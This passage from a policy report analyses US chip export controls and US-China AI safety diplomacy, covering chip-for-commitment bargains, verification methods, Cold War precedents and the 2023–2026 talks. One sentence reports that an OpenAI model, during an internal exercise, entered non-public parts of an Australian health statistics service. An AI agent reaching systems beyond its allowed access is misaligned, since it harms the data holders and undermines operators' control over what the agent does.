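
The second step is weaker than *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests. Chip controls can reduce the number of developers able to train a frontier model, but once one of them publishes its weights, the controls do little to limit who runs a copy. Trivium China reports that about 70 per cent of derivative models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face use Chinese base models, and Schaefer says open weights have become a geopolitical position for China. If scarce chips push Chinese companies to publish more of their models' weights, the controls could lead to fewer developers but more people running powerful models. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, so the controls may be only part of why they do it.

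The author concedes that stopping China from developing frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because the models of the time seemed well below a dangerous level. That judgement looks weaker after the cyber tests of 2026, but it led the author to an unusual proposal to restrict chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent plenty of compute, monitored for dangerous work. The United States could monitor rented chips and cut off access to them, which it can't do with chips it has sold. The author expected Chinese companies to find the monitoring condescending. The November rule took the opposite course by requiring licences for large overseas rentals.

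The dispute over the label depends partly on what "AI safety" means. If it means anything that lowers the risk, the controls count as AI safety as long as the third step is true. Qian's objection is stronger if it means work that people in rival countries can do together. Her usage suits official talks better, because an American negotiator who says "safety" needs the Chinese side not to take it to mean "chip controls".

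### Which objections would justify loosening the controls?

Critics often conflate three claims that call for different responses: that the controls anger China, that they discredit safety as a motive, and that they fail to slow Chinese AI.

If China is angry because it is denied chips, explaining the controls would not resolve that anger, so the anger is a reason to loosen the controls. But the United States would also need to expect that a less resentful China would cooperate more, and that this cooperation would be worth more than the compute China gained.

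The events of early 2026 give only weak support for this expectation. In January Washington opened the way to sales of H200 chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its developers from buying them, to steer demand towards Chinese chips. The two presidents agreed in May to hold AI talks, but alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had already revived interest in talks, so easing the restrictions may have contributed little to the agreement. Anger is also less of an obstacle to incident warnings than to sharing test results, because a resentful government would still want to receive warnings.

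Repairing the damage to safety's credibility as a motive would mostly require Washington to explain its chip controls differently. Suppose an American official proposes that both countries delay any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A Chinese official will wonder whether the proposal is about the weapon or about holding back Chinese companies. If Washington has already described its chip controls as AI safety, the second reading seems natural. Washington could instead defend the controls openly as part of its rivalry with China and keep the word "safety" for measures that also bind American developers. That would answer much of Yuyuan Tantian's complaint and require no changes to licences.

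However, the explanation would have to be true. Sheehan could give it honestly, because he wants safety talks whatever happens to the controls. McGuire and Amodei could not, because both would use the lead that chip controls provide to bring China into an agreement. Chinese readers would be right to conclude that the two men's safety plans depend on holding China back. McGuire and Amodei would have to change their plans or persuade Beijing that an agreement would restrain the United States as well. The government also cannot decide how everyone explains the controls, because American companies publish their own arguments for them and Chinese engineers read those arguments.

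If the controls do not slow Chinese AI at all, the United States should loosen them regardless of how Beijing reacts, because they cost American companies sales without improving security. If the controls slow it somewhat, the United States would have to weigh that benefit against the lost sales.

The claim that the controls don't hold China back is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they anger Beijing. If they don't hold China back, Beijing would have little reason to be grateful for their removal, and if Beijing is angry because they do, lifting them would strengthen a rival. A critic can still hold both claims by arguing that the controls make AI more expensive for Chinese companies without making their models worse, and that Beijing resents both the expense and the intent behind the controls. In that case the United States could ease them at little risk, but the critic would first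 have to show that Chinese models would be no better with more chips.

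## The view that chip access should be exchanged for verified commitments

Supporters of an exchange would loosen the controls only if China accepted safety commitments that outsiders can check. The United States would let China have some of the compute it now withholds, and China would lose that compute if it broke the commitments. Some critics of the controls, by contrast, would loosen them without asking for anything specific in return. The idea of an exchange comes from nuclear policy, and the most detailed proposals copy nuclear institutions.

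### The nuclear bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957, and countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency's inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Treaty members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only where the agency's safeguards apply, so a country that refuses inspection has trouble buying fuel.

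Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips suit a similar bargain. Like enriched uranium, they are scarce and hard to make, and the sites that use them in bulk are large enough to detect. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and then ignore its suppliers.

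The comparison is weaker for inspection. An inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but an AI chip looks the same whatever it has been computing. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so withholding them sacrifices more benefits. Anyone holding a trained model can also copy it, so seizing the chips afterwards doesn't undo a violation.

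China also differs from most countries that signed the treaty, which promised not to start building nuclear weapons. It already has AI developers who trail the Americans by months, so it would have to restrain work in progress, on terms set largely by the country ahead of it. Belfield expects complaints that a chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous technology and countries that aren't. He suggests that rivals might later need something closer to the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear arsenals. That model would suit two competing powers better, but under START neither country gave the other nuclear technology in exchange for its commitments.

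Nuclear inspection also developed slowly. The IAEA agreed its model inspection arrangements only in the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding.

### Four versions of the exchange

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", backed by a new international agency that would set safety standards and monitor compliance. O'Keefe, a lawyer formerly at OpenAI, suggests that the United States and its allies form a club with common safety rules. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Trump should negotiate an "AI deal" directly with Beijing. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes replacing chip sales with monitored renting.

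| Version | What the restricted country gets | What it promises | What happens if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to import advanced chips in large quantities | To regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards and track its chips | Suppliers stop exporting to it until it complies again |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Frontier hardware and software, plus benefits such as subsidised models, computing capacity or cash | To apply common safety standards and help keep high-risk AI from non-members | The club expels it and cuts off hardware and software |
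| AI deal (Brundage and Werner) | Reassurance that the United States does not mean to destabilise its government; no chips specified | Guardrails against catastrophic harm, probably checked by tracking the use of compute | Not specified |
| Monitored renting (*Export Controls Are AI Safety*) | Broad access to rented chips | Nothing from the government; customers accept monitoring for dangerous work | Not specified, though the provider could cut off access |

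The two most detailed schemes contain the least about China. Belfield thinks the new agency would probably start without China because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still offer China a path back to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls did not. The United States weakened that argument in January 2026 when it agreed to license H200 sales to China without asking for any safety commitment.

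O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join his club. He thinks the club would be much weaker without China if China builds an independent chip industry. Both schemes suit countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates better than China. These countries import large numbers of chips, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that they had no effective rules for frontier AI.

Brundage and Werner deal with China directly, but their proposal would hardly exchange chip access for commitments. They believe the controls have slowed China but can only delay its development of very powerful AI. If they are right, access to American chips will be worth less to Beijing every year, and a president who wanted to trade it would do better to start early.

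Monitored renting would be the easiest version to try. The Commerce Department could attach safety conditions to the licences that the November rule already requires for large overseas rentals. For example, customers might have to report any training run above a certain size and test the resulting model before release. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the act would let the department license remote access where it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. However, such conditions would bind individual companies and cover only the chips they rent. A commitment covering all Chinese frontier models would have to come from the Chinese government.

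### How inspectors could check a commitment

Suppose the United States sells a Chinese company 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. In return, Beijing promises that no Chinese developer will release a model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute until the model passes certain tests. To check this, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how much computing they have done, which model the company tested, and whether China has undeclared chips.

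They would start with a registry that records each chip's owner and location. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a basic version: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. To confirm that a chip is where the registry puts it, a server at a known place can send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

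$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. He could try to extract the secret key that the chip uses to answer and put it in another machine near the server. For chips sold legally to China, precise checks would need servers inside the country, and Beijing would have to allow them.

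Next, inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips could have done:

$$C = N \times R \times u \times T,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and $T$ is the time in seconds. An H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If 10,000 of them achieve 40 per cent of that for 30 days, they perform about $10^{25}$ operations. A company that declared training runs totalling $6 \times 10^{24}$ would have to explain the rest.

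Inspectors would not have to take the company's word for what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe three technical sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip runs;
- network taps, which could intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters, which could show how hard the chips are working.

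Inspectors could also rerun a small part of the declared training on a secure computer and compare the results. Baker and colleagues want the analysis kept confidential so that inspectors can check a model without taking a copy of it.

The same records would make test results more reliable, because inspectors could use them to confirm that the model evaluators tested is the one the company trained and later offers to users. This would stop a developer from submitting a weaker version. But the records could not establish whether the test measures the right danger. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, and it would remain even if inspectors could see everything.

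### Finding chips that nobody declared

China could comply at every declared site and still train a forbidden model elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the hardest problem in verification. They estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres drawing at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

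Sales records help to fill the gap. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if a government hid it. Their figure for satellites rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

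Whether this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to reach the highest. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to reach the highest. A high limit therefore leaves inspectors time to notice a violation. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute, so a limit meant to prevent the same danger would have to fall over time.

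### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work, could be ready soonest. They need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, and a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre would be taking an enormous risk.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the chip features and the external devices both needed substantial research, and that until it was done a determined government could probably get around them. Each side would also have to trust the equipment. China would suspect American-designed chips of reporting more than it had agreed to, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip. External devices that both countries had examined might be easier to accept, and inspectors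 could add some of them to existing data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They think inspectors with constant access to the chips, helped by cameras and measuring devices, could prevent violations there, as a last resort by cutting the power. But they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems may be decisive, because China is unlikely to let foreigners guard its best data centres with the power to shut them down. Less intrusive methods would be easier to accept but are not ready.

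Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A similar experiment for AI could begin with a small cluster that held no secrets. Engineers from both countries would run an agreed training job, try to disguise another, and see whether the instruments detected it. Neither government would have to promise anything about real models, and both would get better evidence about what they could verify.

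### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require one of these methods for a different purpose, stopping chip smuggling. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can check whether anyone has diverted them.

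The bill allows facility inspections or statements from the company in place of a tracking signal, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones. A company that knew the date could move chips in or out before the inspectors came. The same weakness would undermine an agreement with China.

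The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, but had never said so in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

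*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the best approach would combine timed signals between chips and servers with physical inspections when the results look suspicious. The cost would be feasible but not trivial. The report finds that tracking would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that it has significant shortcomings the debate has largely neglected. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Independent operation would matter even more in an exchange with China, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept reports from a server that Nvidia or the Commerce Department controlled.

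Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final annual defence bill. It was not yet law. The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

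The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, supports the act partly because location checks would let the United States export more chips without losing track of them. Supporters of an exchange should want the act for the same reason. But a location check shows only whether a chip has moved, not whether a chip in an approved building is being used to train a chatbot or a hacking tool.

The same defence bill could make an exchange harder to offer because it also includes the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced in the House, the act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences for China by joint resolution. A president could veto the resolution, but Beijing would know that Congress might contest any promise of chips.

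### Do controls make chips easier or harder to count?

The existing controls help verification in one respect, because they require exporters to state who is buying the most advanced chips and where the chips are going. There are also few enough manufacturers to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparing for a treaty by tracking chips now and keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries. If chip factories spread before a treaty is in place, inspectors would have many more places to watch.

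Controls also give Chinese companies reasons to avoid these records. A company that smuggles chips has to hide them from American officials and would be reluctant to declare them to an international inspector later. An amnesty could help with the chips it already has. Chips made in China are a more lasting problem, because no foreign government receives a record of their sale. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track, so China would have to let inspectors into the plants it has built to escape American pressure.

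Chris McGuire estimates that China still makes few advanced chips. Inspectors who could count all the foreign chips in China would therefore see most of its advanced compute, but that share would shrink as Chinese production grew.

In principle, selling China more American chips would slow that growth by taking customers from Huawei. Beijing seems determined to prevent this. It discouraged companies from buying the H200, and Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. The United States might have to offer something more attractive, such as Blackwell chips. Offering chipmaking equipment would defeat the purpose, since China would use it to make chips that nobody outside China could count.

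Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the value of any such offer, arguing that smuggling has weakened the controls and that AI progress no longer depends on hardware as much as the policy assumes. If so, China would give little in return for more chips, though it would still give something if its companies lack the compute to train large models and serve their users.

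### What if China keeps the chips and breaks its promise?

A government that has received its chips can keep using them after expelling the inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had this problem with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country leave his club with the chips and model weights it had received. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says it is difficult to design shared export controls that still work if a member later breaks the agreement.

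Belfield answers that old chips soon lose their value, so a country that broke its promise would stop receiving new ones and fall behind the frontier. Delivering chips in small instalments would strengthen this penalty, because China would never hold many chips for which it hadn't yet met its commitments. However, a country behind the frontier can still do serious harm. Old chips can keep running a dangerous model, and better methods make them more useful over time.

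The supplier could also restrict what the chips can do. Belfield describes chips with slower connections, which would be harder to combine into a large training cluster. Manufacturers could make chips that are good at running models but poor at training them, though engineers could probably adapt such chips for training with some effort.

Another possibility is a chip that needs regular electronic permission to keep working. Withholding permission would be close to recalling the chip, so China would probably refuse this arrangement. A hospital's AI system could stop working because of a dispute between the two governments over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect China from arbitrary American decisions, but a Chinese representative with a veto could also block penalties for breaking China's commitments.

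Renting is the safest way for the United States to offer chip access in exchange for commitments, and the least attractive to China, because the provider can cut it off. Some risk remains, because a company that has finished training a model can take it elsewhere.

### Does a price make the commitment worse?

Matt Sheehan's objection, that a country will be half-hearted about safety work it does only for payment, has less force when outsiders can see the result. Payment can also secure precautions that a country wouldn't take on its own. Suppose again that China would lose 10 by delaying, and that the delay would prevent damage worth 7 in each country. China wouldn't delay on its own, but it would gain from doing so if it received chips worth a little more than 3 to it in return. The United States would also gain if it lost less than 7 by giving up the chips.

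That last condition is hard to meet. The chips could help China's military, its hackers and its AI companies even if Beijing kept every safety promise. Inspectors could look for forbidden military work, but this would require much more intrusive checks than confirming that a company had tested its latest model. Washington might also trade chip access for precautions that China would have taken anyway, and Beijing would have a reason to hold some back until it got access.

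These problems favour trading chips for a few demanding and visible commitments. McGuire doubts that the United States could verify China's compliance with any limit, but some limits hardly need inspectors. If Beijing promised that companies would not publish the weights of models that fail a biological weapons test, American evaluators could download and test every new Chinese release. They would learn of a violation only after publication, when nobody could withdraw the model, but Washington could still stop the next delivery of chips. This check would miss secret models and models that companies offered only to the Chinese army.

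China has a verification problem too, because it can easily count the chips that arrive but can't be sure of next year's delivery. The United States has changed its terms repeatedly since 2022, and the next Congress may be less willing to sell than the president who made the deal. China would therefore want as many chips as possible at the start, while the United States would want to hold them back until it had seen China comply.

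## What happened when technology controls and safety talks ran at the same time

If controls destroy the trust that safety talks need, talks should break down when controls tighten and recover when they loosen. If a rival accepts limits only after falling far behind, countries should agree to limits when one of them dominates. The Cold War provides four decades of evidence on both. The United States and China have been discussing AI for only three years, but their record involves the controls and risks now in dispute.

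### The Cold War embargo

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. By 1963 its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. The lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment, and civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools and later computers. CoCom lasted until 1994, so Washington and Moscow negotiated all their major Cold War nuclear agreements while these controls were in force.

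In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link that was working ten weeks later. Each sent the other machines that printed the sender's alphabet. Both encrypted their messages with commercially available Norwegian equipment, so neither had to reveal its own coding methods. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that planes leaving American carriers were going to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have taken the planes for an attack.

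In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. In 1971 Washington and Moscow each promised to warn the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise is the closest Cold War counterpart to a channel for reporting AI incidents. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of shorter-range missiles.

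The embargo was still active policy when the United States and the Soviet Union reached these agreements. In November 1962 NATO asked its members to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe, which it needed for an oil pipeline, and West Germany blocked its steel companies from delivering pipe they had already agreed to sell. The hotline agreement followed seven months later. In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol that summer, and in December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the missile treaty.

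Controls sometimes tightened as agreements stalled because a separate event caused both. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led the United States to insist that CoCom stop granting exceptions for sales to Moscow. It also led President Jimmy Carter to ask the Senate to put off approving a new arms treaty. These two decisions are therefore not evidence that tighter controls caused the treaty to fail.

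### Did an American lead produce the limits?

Chris McGuire thinks China will accept limits only when American AI frightens it. The events of 1963 partly support him, because the Soviet Union made agreements with the United States when it had about 4,000 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 28,000. But those agreements let both countries keep building weapons. The two countries didn't freeze the number of their missile launchers until 1972, after the Soviet Union had spent the intervening years catching up. By then it had about 1,600 land-based launchers, built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

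McGuire could answer that the United States still led in important technologies in 1972, including missile defence. Soviet leaders wanted the treaty restricting missile defences partly because they feared an American system would work better than theirs. So the American lead helped to produce a limit on that technology, while rough equality in launchers made it possible to freeze their numbers. This gives some support to using a lead as leverage, but it doesn't suggest that a wider lead produces a better agreement.

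### How the chip controls differ from CoCom

The Soviet Union could already make its own warheads and missiles when CoCom withheld Western goods from it, so it could discuss those weapons without discussing machine tools. Chips, however, are a direct input to the AI systems that safety talks would limit, and China still wants more of them than it can make. This difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it matters a great deal for an agreement to pace AI development. Such an agreement would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can't detect a training run from another continent the way they could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

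The embargo was also harder to bargain away than today's chip controls. CoCom's fifteen governments revised their lists slowly, and each could object to another's sale, so a Soviet negotiator could not expect an American president to drop the embargo on the spot. Trump can change the terms for a particular chip within weeks, and has done so. The Soviet Union also had few economic ways to retaliate against the West, whereas China can stop shipments of minerals that American factories need.

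### Bletchley and Geneva

The US Commerce Department released its wider chip controls two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, which was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The controls were due to take effect two weeks after the summit. China still sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. But it was not among the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading companies on the second day to test models before release.

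On 15 November, two days before the controls took effect, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

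MacCarthy and Schonander's description of American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats is incomplete. Yang was a diplomat, but China also sent staff from its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries. Both leaders of the American delegation were policy officials, and the delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

Each side explained how it was approaching the risks of AI. The Americans then raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. On the same day, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50 per cent. The delegations announced no agreement and no date for another meeting, and none took place before Biden left office.

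Discussion of the chip controls clearly took up some of the time in Geneva. It is less clear that the controls prevented an agreement, since neither government had publicly proposed one. The two countries still cooperated at the United Nations, where the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI in July 2024, four months after China had co-sponsored an American one.

### The statement on nuclear decisions

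When Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already declared this as its own policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. Sixteen days later, the Commerce Department released the December package of export controls on Chinese chipmaking. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). All three are used in semiconductors, satellites or military equipment. Neither government withdrew the statement on nuclear weapons.

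Beijing sometimes cancels talks to show anger, but the clearest cases concern Taiwan. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited the island, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and meetings between the Chinese and American militaries on safety at sea. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. When Washington restricted chip exports, Beijing protested and sometimes restricted mineral exports in return.

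That pattern supports the case for separate tracks, since China appears to have kept the subjects apart without any agreement to do so. But China had little to suspend in the AI talks. There was a single meeting in Geneva, and China may have seen more value in complaining about the controls there in person than in calling the meeting off.

### Eighteen months without talks

The two governments held no further official round of AI talks before the Beijing summit in May 2026. In the meantime, the Trump administration restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, let Nvidia resume them that summer, and opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026. Talks did not resume after either decision to loosen controls, which suggests that controls were not the main obstacle.

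The change of government in Washington explains the gap better. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI that the United States refused to sign. Jake Sullivan noted that the Trump administration showed little interest in an AI dialogue until Mythos appeared.

The two governments made a deal involving technology controls during these months, but it did not cover safety. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, Washington suspended the new ownership rule for a year and China suspended its new controls. So Beijing will bargain over American controls when it has something Washington urgently needs, but it has not so far used safety cooperation to bargain in this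 way.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump announced his visit to Beijing after the truce in South Korea, months before Anthropic revealed Mythos. During the visit in May 2026, he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue, but the two governments did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Incidents involving American AI agents made the idea more urgent over the summer. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

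Relations over AI were getting worse in other ways. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the system could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that it required the two sides to recognise a shared vulnerability, though they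 did not have to trust each other.

The safety talks were in practice part of the trade talks. The Chinese and US teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, adds that officials also prepared the next round within the trade consultations. A collapse of the trade truce could therefore interrupt the AI dialogue even if nobody intended it to.

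It isn't clear whether the New York meeting was the first round. United Daily News and China's ambassador in Washington count it as the first. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

A few days after the New York meeting, Xi came to Washington for a three-day visit. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Besides the incident channel, the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had put off tougher chip limits, so the two governments had no new American chip restriction to argue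 over at the time.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 17 November, the day after the United States released its rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry said the measures departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also called for consultation, which left room to avoid a confrontation. Its appeal to the presidents' consensus suggests Beijing thought the truce covered chips, although Jamieson Greer had said the two leaders did not discuss chip controls in May.

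The meetings went ahead anyway. Chinese and US military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for talks on safety at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). China had suspended these talks in 2022 over Taiwan. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that they should lengthen the list of subjects for cooperation and shorten the list of problems, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*.

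On 24 November, a week after the threat, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy attached to the Commerce Ministry, described this as goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China left its separate ban on sales to the American military in force. It had not dropped its threat over the chip rule, but it did not use this easy opportunity to carry it out.

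### What was agreed and what was done

| Talks | Chip policy at the time | What the two governments agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wider controls released but not yet in force | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | An international network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024 without China |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Wider controls in force | Nothing announced | No second meeting under Biden |
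| Lima, November 2024 | December package about to appear | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No published rules or checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales allowed under licence | Talks on AI, without formal arrangements | The New York meeting in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Tougher limits postponed | A dialogue and an incident channel | By mid-November, no public threshold or named staff |
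| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rule on rented chips released three days earlier | According to Bessent, humans involved in major military operations | No written text |

The safety talks have produced mostly meetings and statements. The incident channel would be the first working arrangement, but seven weeks after the September summit, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what the recipient of an alert should do. United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

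The military understanding is even less definite than the nuclear statement. It did not appear in any written text after the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account included keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

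Neither government has publicly shown that it tested, delayed or withheld an AI system because of something agreed with the other. Some changes might be secret, particularly in nuclear command. The record so far shows that the two countries can meet, issue statements and plan a channel while restrictions are in place, but it provides little evidence about whether they could agree to slow down.

### Why relations improved in 2026

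Fear of AI better explains why the talks covered AI than why the summits took place. Mythos appeared a month before the Beijing summit, and Washington proposed the notification system two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in the summer's worst incidents were American, so both sides had a practical reason to want a channel. Beijing would want a warning if an American agent entered a Chinese network, and Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But Trump had decided to visit Beijing before any of these events.

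The trade truce gave the leaders a reason to keep meeting. By November 2026, their earlier summits had produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, new bodies for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI officials could use existing meetings. But the truce cannot fully explain the AI dialogue, because it had been in place for about six months before the leaders took up the dialogue.

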